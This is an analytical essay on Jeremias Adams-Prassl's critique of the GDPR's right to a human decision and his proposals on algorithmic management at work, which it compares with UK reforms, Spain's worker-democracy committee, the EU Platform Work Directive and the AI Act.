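Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people keep at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The idea goes back to a French law of 1978.

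In *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), Adams-Prassl asked whether such a general right should exist. He identified several aims behind it, including letting people influence decisions about themselves and stopping decision-makers from using a machine to avoid responsibility. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, presented in 2026, he added accuracy and individual dignity to these aims and concluded that the right "has failed on all counts".

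Part of his complaint is that the scope of Article 22 is unclear. Lawyers disagree on whether it bans solely automated decisions by default or gives people a right they have to invoke. Mike (2026), for instance, treats it as a qualified prohibition in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*. It is also unclear when a decision is "solely" automated, for example when software ranks job applicants and a recruiter reads every application but spends hardly any time on the bottom tenth.

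The Court of Justice addressed part of this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely a person was to repay a loan and passed the score to lenders, who made the final choice. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants for employers. The ruling closes a loophole, since a firm can't escape Article 22 just by having someone sign off on the score. But Adams-Prassl thought the ruling had added to the confusion, and it does leave employers unsure how much their staff may rely on a score before it counts as an automated decision.

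His deeper objection is that human review often does not work. Reviewers get tired and approve whatever the system recommends. Under official guidance, they need the authority and competence to change the result, but someone with both may still lack the time. He also pointed to what the American scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price call the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", and the trap is to assume that combining the two gives you the best of both. A person might add new errors or overrule the software when it was right. The EU's data protection supervisor likewise warned that simply adding a human is not enough (EDPS, 2025).

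Adams-Prassl would replace the general right with rules for particular settings. These would ban automating a few decisions and put people before, after and above the loop for the rest. This broadly fits the Blueprint, because the team had already rejected a wider ban in 2023 as too uncertain, and his 2025 outline still gives dismissal as an example of a decision that the law could reserve for people. The Blueprint needs a separate rule on dismissal because an employer that met the test in its second proposal could also claim an exception to Article 22. That proposal allows most systems only if they are necessary for the employment contract, and contractual necessity is one of the exceptions.

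His criticism also does little to weaken the case for a right to human review. A reviewer handling a complaint hears from the worker what the system got wrong, and perhaps new facts, while a reviewer who approves hundreds of recommendations has little reason to question any of them. The team also wanted reviewers to be able to overturn a result without fear of retaliation.

The ban on automated dismissal is harder to defend on his own terms. It requires "meaningful" human involvement, the same standard that has caused so much trouble under Article 22. A manager who confirms a dismissal after six automated warnings may be no more careful than a lender reading a credit score. Dismissals are rarer than routine decisions, so the manager has more time, and there would at least be an identifiable person to ask for reasons. That is a good reason to make someone responsible, but it does not show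 that the decision will be more accurate.

Job applicants have the most to lose if the general right is removed. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 is meant to cover, and the Blueprint would not ban automated rejection. The applicant from the women's college could ask for a review, but she would first have to suspect that something had gone wrong, and she would have no union or works council in the firm that rejected her. "Failed on all counts" seems too strong, because a rule that firms often evade may still stop some of them from fully automating rejections.

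### What changed in Britain

Britain has since made a change close to the one he recommends. Adams-Prassl told Oxford Law Faculty that "as of January 2026" people there would no longer have a general right to a human decision. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and kept more protection than his remark suggests.

According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, organisations previously needed explicit consent, contractual necessity or specific legal authority to make a significant decision purely by automation. They can now rely on other grounds, such as their legitimate interests, but the stricter limits still apply to sensitive information such as health data. For every significant automated decision, an organisation must tell people that the process is automated, let them make representations and contest the result, and offer meaningful human intervention.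 Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The change does not apply to decisions made before 5 February.

British workers have therefore lost the general restriction on automated decisions but can still ask for a person to intervene. Britain has relied mainly on what the Blueprint calls humans after the loop. An employer with a legitimate interest can now automate a dismissal if it uses no sensitive data and offers human intervention to anyone who asks. None of the four safeguards gives worker representatives a role.

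## Policy advice and public views on AI at work

Much of Adams-Prassl's policy work has been talks and informal advice, which carry less weight than an official role. In February 2020 he joined the Swedish prime minister and the heads of the OECD and the International Labour Organization (ILO) on a panel on the future of negotiation between employers and unions. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Jeremias Adams-Prassl speaks at OECD conference on Social Dialogue*, he drew on *Humans as a Service* to argue that labour market regulation supports innovation and growth as well as decent work.

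On 3 February 2025 he gave the opening keynote at a Brussels conference hosted by the ILO and the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups. Oxford Faculty of Law's *Jeremias Adams-Prassl’s Keynote at High-Level conference of the ILO & EESC* lists the ILO's director-general and ministers from six countries among the participants. The invitation shows that officials wanted to hear from him, but does not show that they changed a policy afterwards.

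According to the University of Oxford's *Regulating algorithmic management to ensure a fairer future for workers*, the iManage team helped EU legislators with the Platform Work Directive and helped the TUC write its draft AI at Work Bill, a model law from the unions rather than a government bill. The team also advised people involved in ILO negotiations on platform work. The ILO has since adopted a treaty on the subject, which governments still have to ratify.

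### Spain's committee on democracy at work

Spain formally appointed Adams-Prassl to a committee of 13 experts chaired by the Louvain sociologist Isabelle Ferreras. Yolanda Díaz, the country's labour minister and second deputy prime minister, who had also been at the Brussels conference, presented the committee on 20 February 2025.

The committee's mandate came from Article 129.2 of the Spanish Constitution. As quoted in the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's *Yolanda Díaz presenta la comisión internacional de personas expertas* (2025), the article requires public authorities to promote participation in companies, encourage cooperatives and help workers gain access to "la propiedad de los medios de producción" (ownership of the means of production). In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Reimagining the future of work*, a June 2026 podcast with Adams-Prassl, Ferreras said that Spain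 had done practically nothing about the article in almost 50 years. The ministry wanted a plan for putting it into effect. The committee spent a week in Madrid in June 2025 hearing from companies, unions and campaigners, but left the bargaining over any new law to the government, employers and unions.

Ferreras (2026), in *Two Promises to Those Who Work*, presented the result to Díaz on 2 February 2026. The two promises are a voice in the firm and a share in owning it. According to Ara's *Spain lags behind the rest of Europe in worker representation within companies* (2026), the report runs to nearly 500 pages and finds that 13 of the 27 EU countries give workers board-level rights in both private and public companies. Spain is one of six that recognise such rights only in public companies, and weakly. The committee's main proposals were:

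- **Board seats:** workers would elect a third of the board in firms with 50 to 1,000 employees, and half in larger ones.
- **Ownership:** workers would get at least 2 per cent of the shares in companies with 25 or more employees. New funds and loans would help them buy firms whose owners are retiring, since about a third of the owners of small and medium-sized firms will retire within a decade.
- **Supply chains:** large companies would have to identify everyone around the world whose work contributes to their business, including people who label data for AI, with a view to giving them representation.
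- **Incentives:** a public index would score how democratic each firm is, and the state would adjust taxes, subsidies and access to public contracts to match.
- **AI:** worker representatives would have to agree before an employer introduced an AI system.

*Towards a Right to Shape AI* (2026), by the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, sets out how the last of these would work. In Spain, the works council could approve, change or veto systems used in hiring, monitoring, evaluation, customer service or production. The committee also wanted this right for European Works Councils, the elected bodies that multinationals currently only have to inform and consult. A multinational that wanted software to score its call-centre staff, for example, would need separate majorities on its board and in the works council, so either could block the plan. The company would also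 have to pay for two experts a year to advise the council, one of them on AI.

This goes well beyond the Blueprint, which proposes consultation as a minimum and co-determination on algorithms only in countries that already have co-determination. A Spanish works council could therefore stop the scoring software under the committee's plan, but under the Blueprint its objection could be overruled. Adams-Prassl put his name to the committee's plan in February 2026 and reissued the Blueprint in June. The two are compatible because the Blueprint sets only a minimum, but he has not made clear which he would recommend to a country like Britain.

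The veto has the opposite weakness to consultation, because it covers so much. The committee applies it to AI systems whose main purpose is to shape the content of work, and also to anything "linked to working life". Once ordinary office software includes AI features, that could cover many routine updates. The committee expects less conflict and litigation because workers will trust tools they have approved. That seems plausible for a major new system, but a council that has to vote on every small one may have little time left for the major ones.

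The report is best read as a joint position that Adams-Prassl endorsed, because it is hard to say how much of it is his own work. His name comes second, but the names after the chair's are in alphabetical order. The AI proposal is the closest to his research, while the double majority comes from Ferreras, who argued in a 2017 book that firms should have two chambers, one for investors and one for workers.

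Díaz planned to open talks with employers and unions. The reform is part of the governing coalition's agreement. She told reporters in February that she wanted it within a "short period of time" but gave no date.

### The Oxford conference of June 2026

On 25 June 2026, Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and its Bonavero Institute of Human Rights hosted a one-day conference on the "right to shape AI". In the programme, Institute for Ethics in AI's *Reimagining the Future of Work* (2026), Adams-Prassl and Ferreras each had 15 minutes to present their proposals, between keynotes from Díaz and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, wants AI to extend what workers can do rather than replace them.

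Afternoon panels discussed the Blueprint's eight proposals and the committee's five. One panel covered consultation, the AI veto and board seats. Its speakers included Valerio De Stefano, who had argued for bargaining over algorithms, and Martin Gruber-Risak of Austria's social ministry, who had written the Uber article with Adams-Prassl under the name Martin Risak. Two representatives of Kenya's Data Labelers Association were on the panels about global supply chains. IBM was the only company with a panellist, so lawyers and unions probably tested the proposals more thoroughly than the firms that would have to follow them did.

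In the podcast, Adams-Prassl argued that businesses would benefit too. Most of them buy AI systems and then have to adapt them to the way they work. An outside consultant may know the software but not the business, while a works council knows how people do the job. He said German firms that worked with their councils had ended up with tools that staff accepted, often without "some of the creepier features". Many employers had never wanted those features and had sometimes switched them on by accident. He cited research by the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the German unions. The German example supports his argument when nobody wants a feature, but it is weaker evidence for cases where an employer wants monitoring that its staff oppose.

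### Did the Blueprint shape the Platform Work Directive?

According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *iManage Team Project, led by Jeremias Adams-Prassl and Six Silberman*, the directive adopted "several provisions" of the Blueprint and so gave new rights to 43 million gig workers. Adams-Prassl also wrote in a February 2025 letter to colleagues that the EU had enacted several elements of the Blueprint. The University of Oxford makes the more modest claim that the team "assisted legislators".

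The Blueprint can't have put algorithms on the directive's agenda. The European Commission proposed the directive on 9 December 2021, eight months after iManage began, and the proposal already had a chapter on algorithmic management. The Blueprint came out in 2023 and cites that chapter. It could still have changed the text during the negotiations, since the EU didn't adopt the final version until October 2024. The team had an opportunity to influence the text when, according to CORDIS, it discussed a draft with members of the European Parliament and Commission officials at a workshop that followed a conference in early summer 2022.

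Two provisions show how mixed the evidence is:

| Subject | Commission proposal, 2021 | Blueprint, 2023 | Directive, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' data | Platforms may process only data "strictly necessary" for the contract | Systems must be strictly necessary for the contract, or serve a legal duty or vital interests | Bans on particular uses, such as processing private conversations |
| Ending the relationship | Written reasons, and a review on request | A person must be meaningfully involved in a dismissal | A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a contract or account, or any equally harmful one |

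The Commission used the strict test for data before the Blueprint did, so the test can't have come from the Blueprint. The rules on dismissal are better evidence of Oxford's influence. The Commission's proposal let workers challenge a decision after it was made. The Blueprint called for a person to take part before the decision, and the final text requires this.

But the final rule differs from the Blueprint's. It covers suspensions and restrictions, whereas the team wanted a human in the loop only for dismissal, and it does not require the human involvement to be "meaningful". Legislators could also have started from Article 22 of the GDPR, which already restricted automated decisions. An amendment or a negotiator's account that traced the wording to the team would settle the question. Without one, the team can be said to have taken part in the discussions, and parts of the directive resemble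 its proposals, but the sequence of events does not show that legislators adopted them.

The figure of 43 million comes from a forecast the Commission made when it proposed the directive. It estimated that 28 million people in the EU worked through platforms and expected 43 million by 2025. The number includes people with a side job and those who are genuinely self-employed. Using it makes some sense when discussing the rules on algorithms, because the human-decision rule protects anyone "performing platform work", whatever their employment status.

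It makes less sense for the directive's other main reform, which presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. That reform mainly helps people whom platforms have wrongly labelled as self-employed, who the Commission estimates are about one in five platform workers. Most of the people covered by either reform were still waiting for their rights in 2025, because each country first had to write the directive into its own law.

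The deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026, and most countries missed it. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having passed the necessary laws, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. About half of the other 24 were debating bills, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can also take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which last year fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a whistleblower directive.

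### Rules for every workplace

The directive does not protect a warehouse worker or an accountant whose employer uses the same kind of software, but the planned Quality Jobs Act might. In December 2025 the European Parliament called for EU action in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*. In July 2026 the European Commission listed algorithmic management as one of five priorities in *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*. That consultation with employers and unions ran until 28 September, and DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* noted that the Commission had not decided between one directive and several.

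The commissioner in charge, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped to adopt the proposal in early December. The Commission had apparently not done so by 5 December 2026, when its *Future of Work in Europe* still referred to consultations. Even a prompt proposal would need the agreement of Parliament and the member states, which took almost three years for the Platform Work Directive.

Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 EU survey of small and medium-sized companies, and some somewhat larger ones, in which 42 per cent already used AI or algorithmic management. Performance monitoring was among the current uses that 36 per cent named.

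### Existing law and the AI Act

Adams-Prassl thinks existing law gives workers some protection in the meantime. In September 2023, after speaking to a group of British parliamentarians, he wrote *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (2023), a post for the Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation. He argued that discrimination is illegal whether a person or a machine does it. He also pointed out that British courts read a duty of mutual trust and confidence into every employment contract, which is hard to reconcile with managers being unable to understand or control the system that dismisses their staff.

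Cases from other countries support him. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software had discriminated against riders by cutting their access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. The Netherlands had not yet put the Platform Work Directive into law, so the regulators must have relied on older rules, presumably the GDPR. If they relied on Article 22, the fine would weaken his claim that the right to a human decision "has failed on all counts".

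He is less impressed by the EU's AI Act, which sets rules for AI across the whole economy. In an early 2026 interview with the Catalan newspaper *Ara*, he said it created a lot of bureaucracy without doing much to protect people, because it applied a single set of rules to health care, finance and employment. The Act is not quite as uniform as that suggests, since it classes some systems used in employment as high-risk. But the duties this brings are general ones, such as oversight and transparency, while employment law governs matters such as a works council's role or the grounds for a dismissal. His criticism is consistent with the rest of his work, in which he prefers rules for particular settings to general ones. He did welcome the Act's recognition that several companies may be responsible for one AI system.

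### Jobs and productivity

He has said for years that the quality of jobs deserves more attention than their number. The Blueprint stated in 2023 that fears of mass technological unemployment "continue to prove unfounded". He was a little more cautious in the *Ara* interview, saying that "we must consider" job losses but that they should not distract from debates about how people work. He added that technology also creates jobs and that earlier predictions of mass unemployment had mostly failed.

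Aloisi and De Stefano cite a recent study that supports his concern about job quality. The study, by the EU agency Eurofound, links algorithmic performance monitoring to job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This is an association, and it may arise partly because employers monitor harder jobs more. His case for giving job losses less attention is weaker. Past forecasts about other machines are a poor guide to what AI will do, and his own research began with the observation that software was replacing managers, which is itself a form of job loss.

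"We're not seeing any productivity impact in the statistics," he told *Ara*. He thought marketing and the fear of missing out explained much of the investment in AI. He said recruitment software that judges people's teamwork from a three-minute video was a random number generator, and that language models produced "something vaguely plausible, nothing more than that". Having AI write a report would save him time, he said, but the colleague who had to review it might lose more.

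The OECD experiment that Aloisi and De Stefano cite found productivity gains at three German firms, and the gains remained when the firms consulted their workers. Results from three firms can't refute what he said about national data, but they suggest that some workplaces can gain even when national statistics show no improvement.

His description of language models was already too sweeping when he gave it. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof combines a language model with a search program trained by trial and error. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a proof that was only vaguely plausible would have failed.

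His point about the colleague who has to review the report is more convincing, because no program can check most office writing in this way. Aloisi and De Stefano also worry that employers will expect more from staff who use AI, even when those staff spend much of their time correcting its mistakes. An employer that counts the reports but not the hours spent fixing them could easily record a productivity gain that does not exist.
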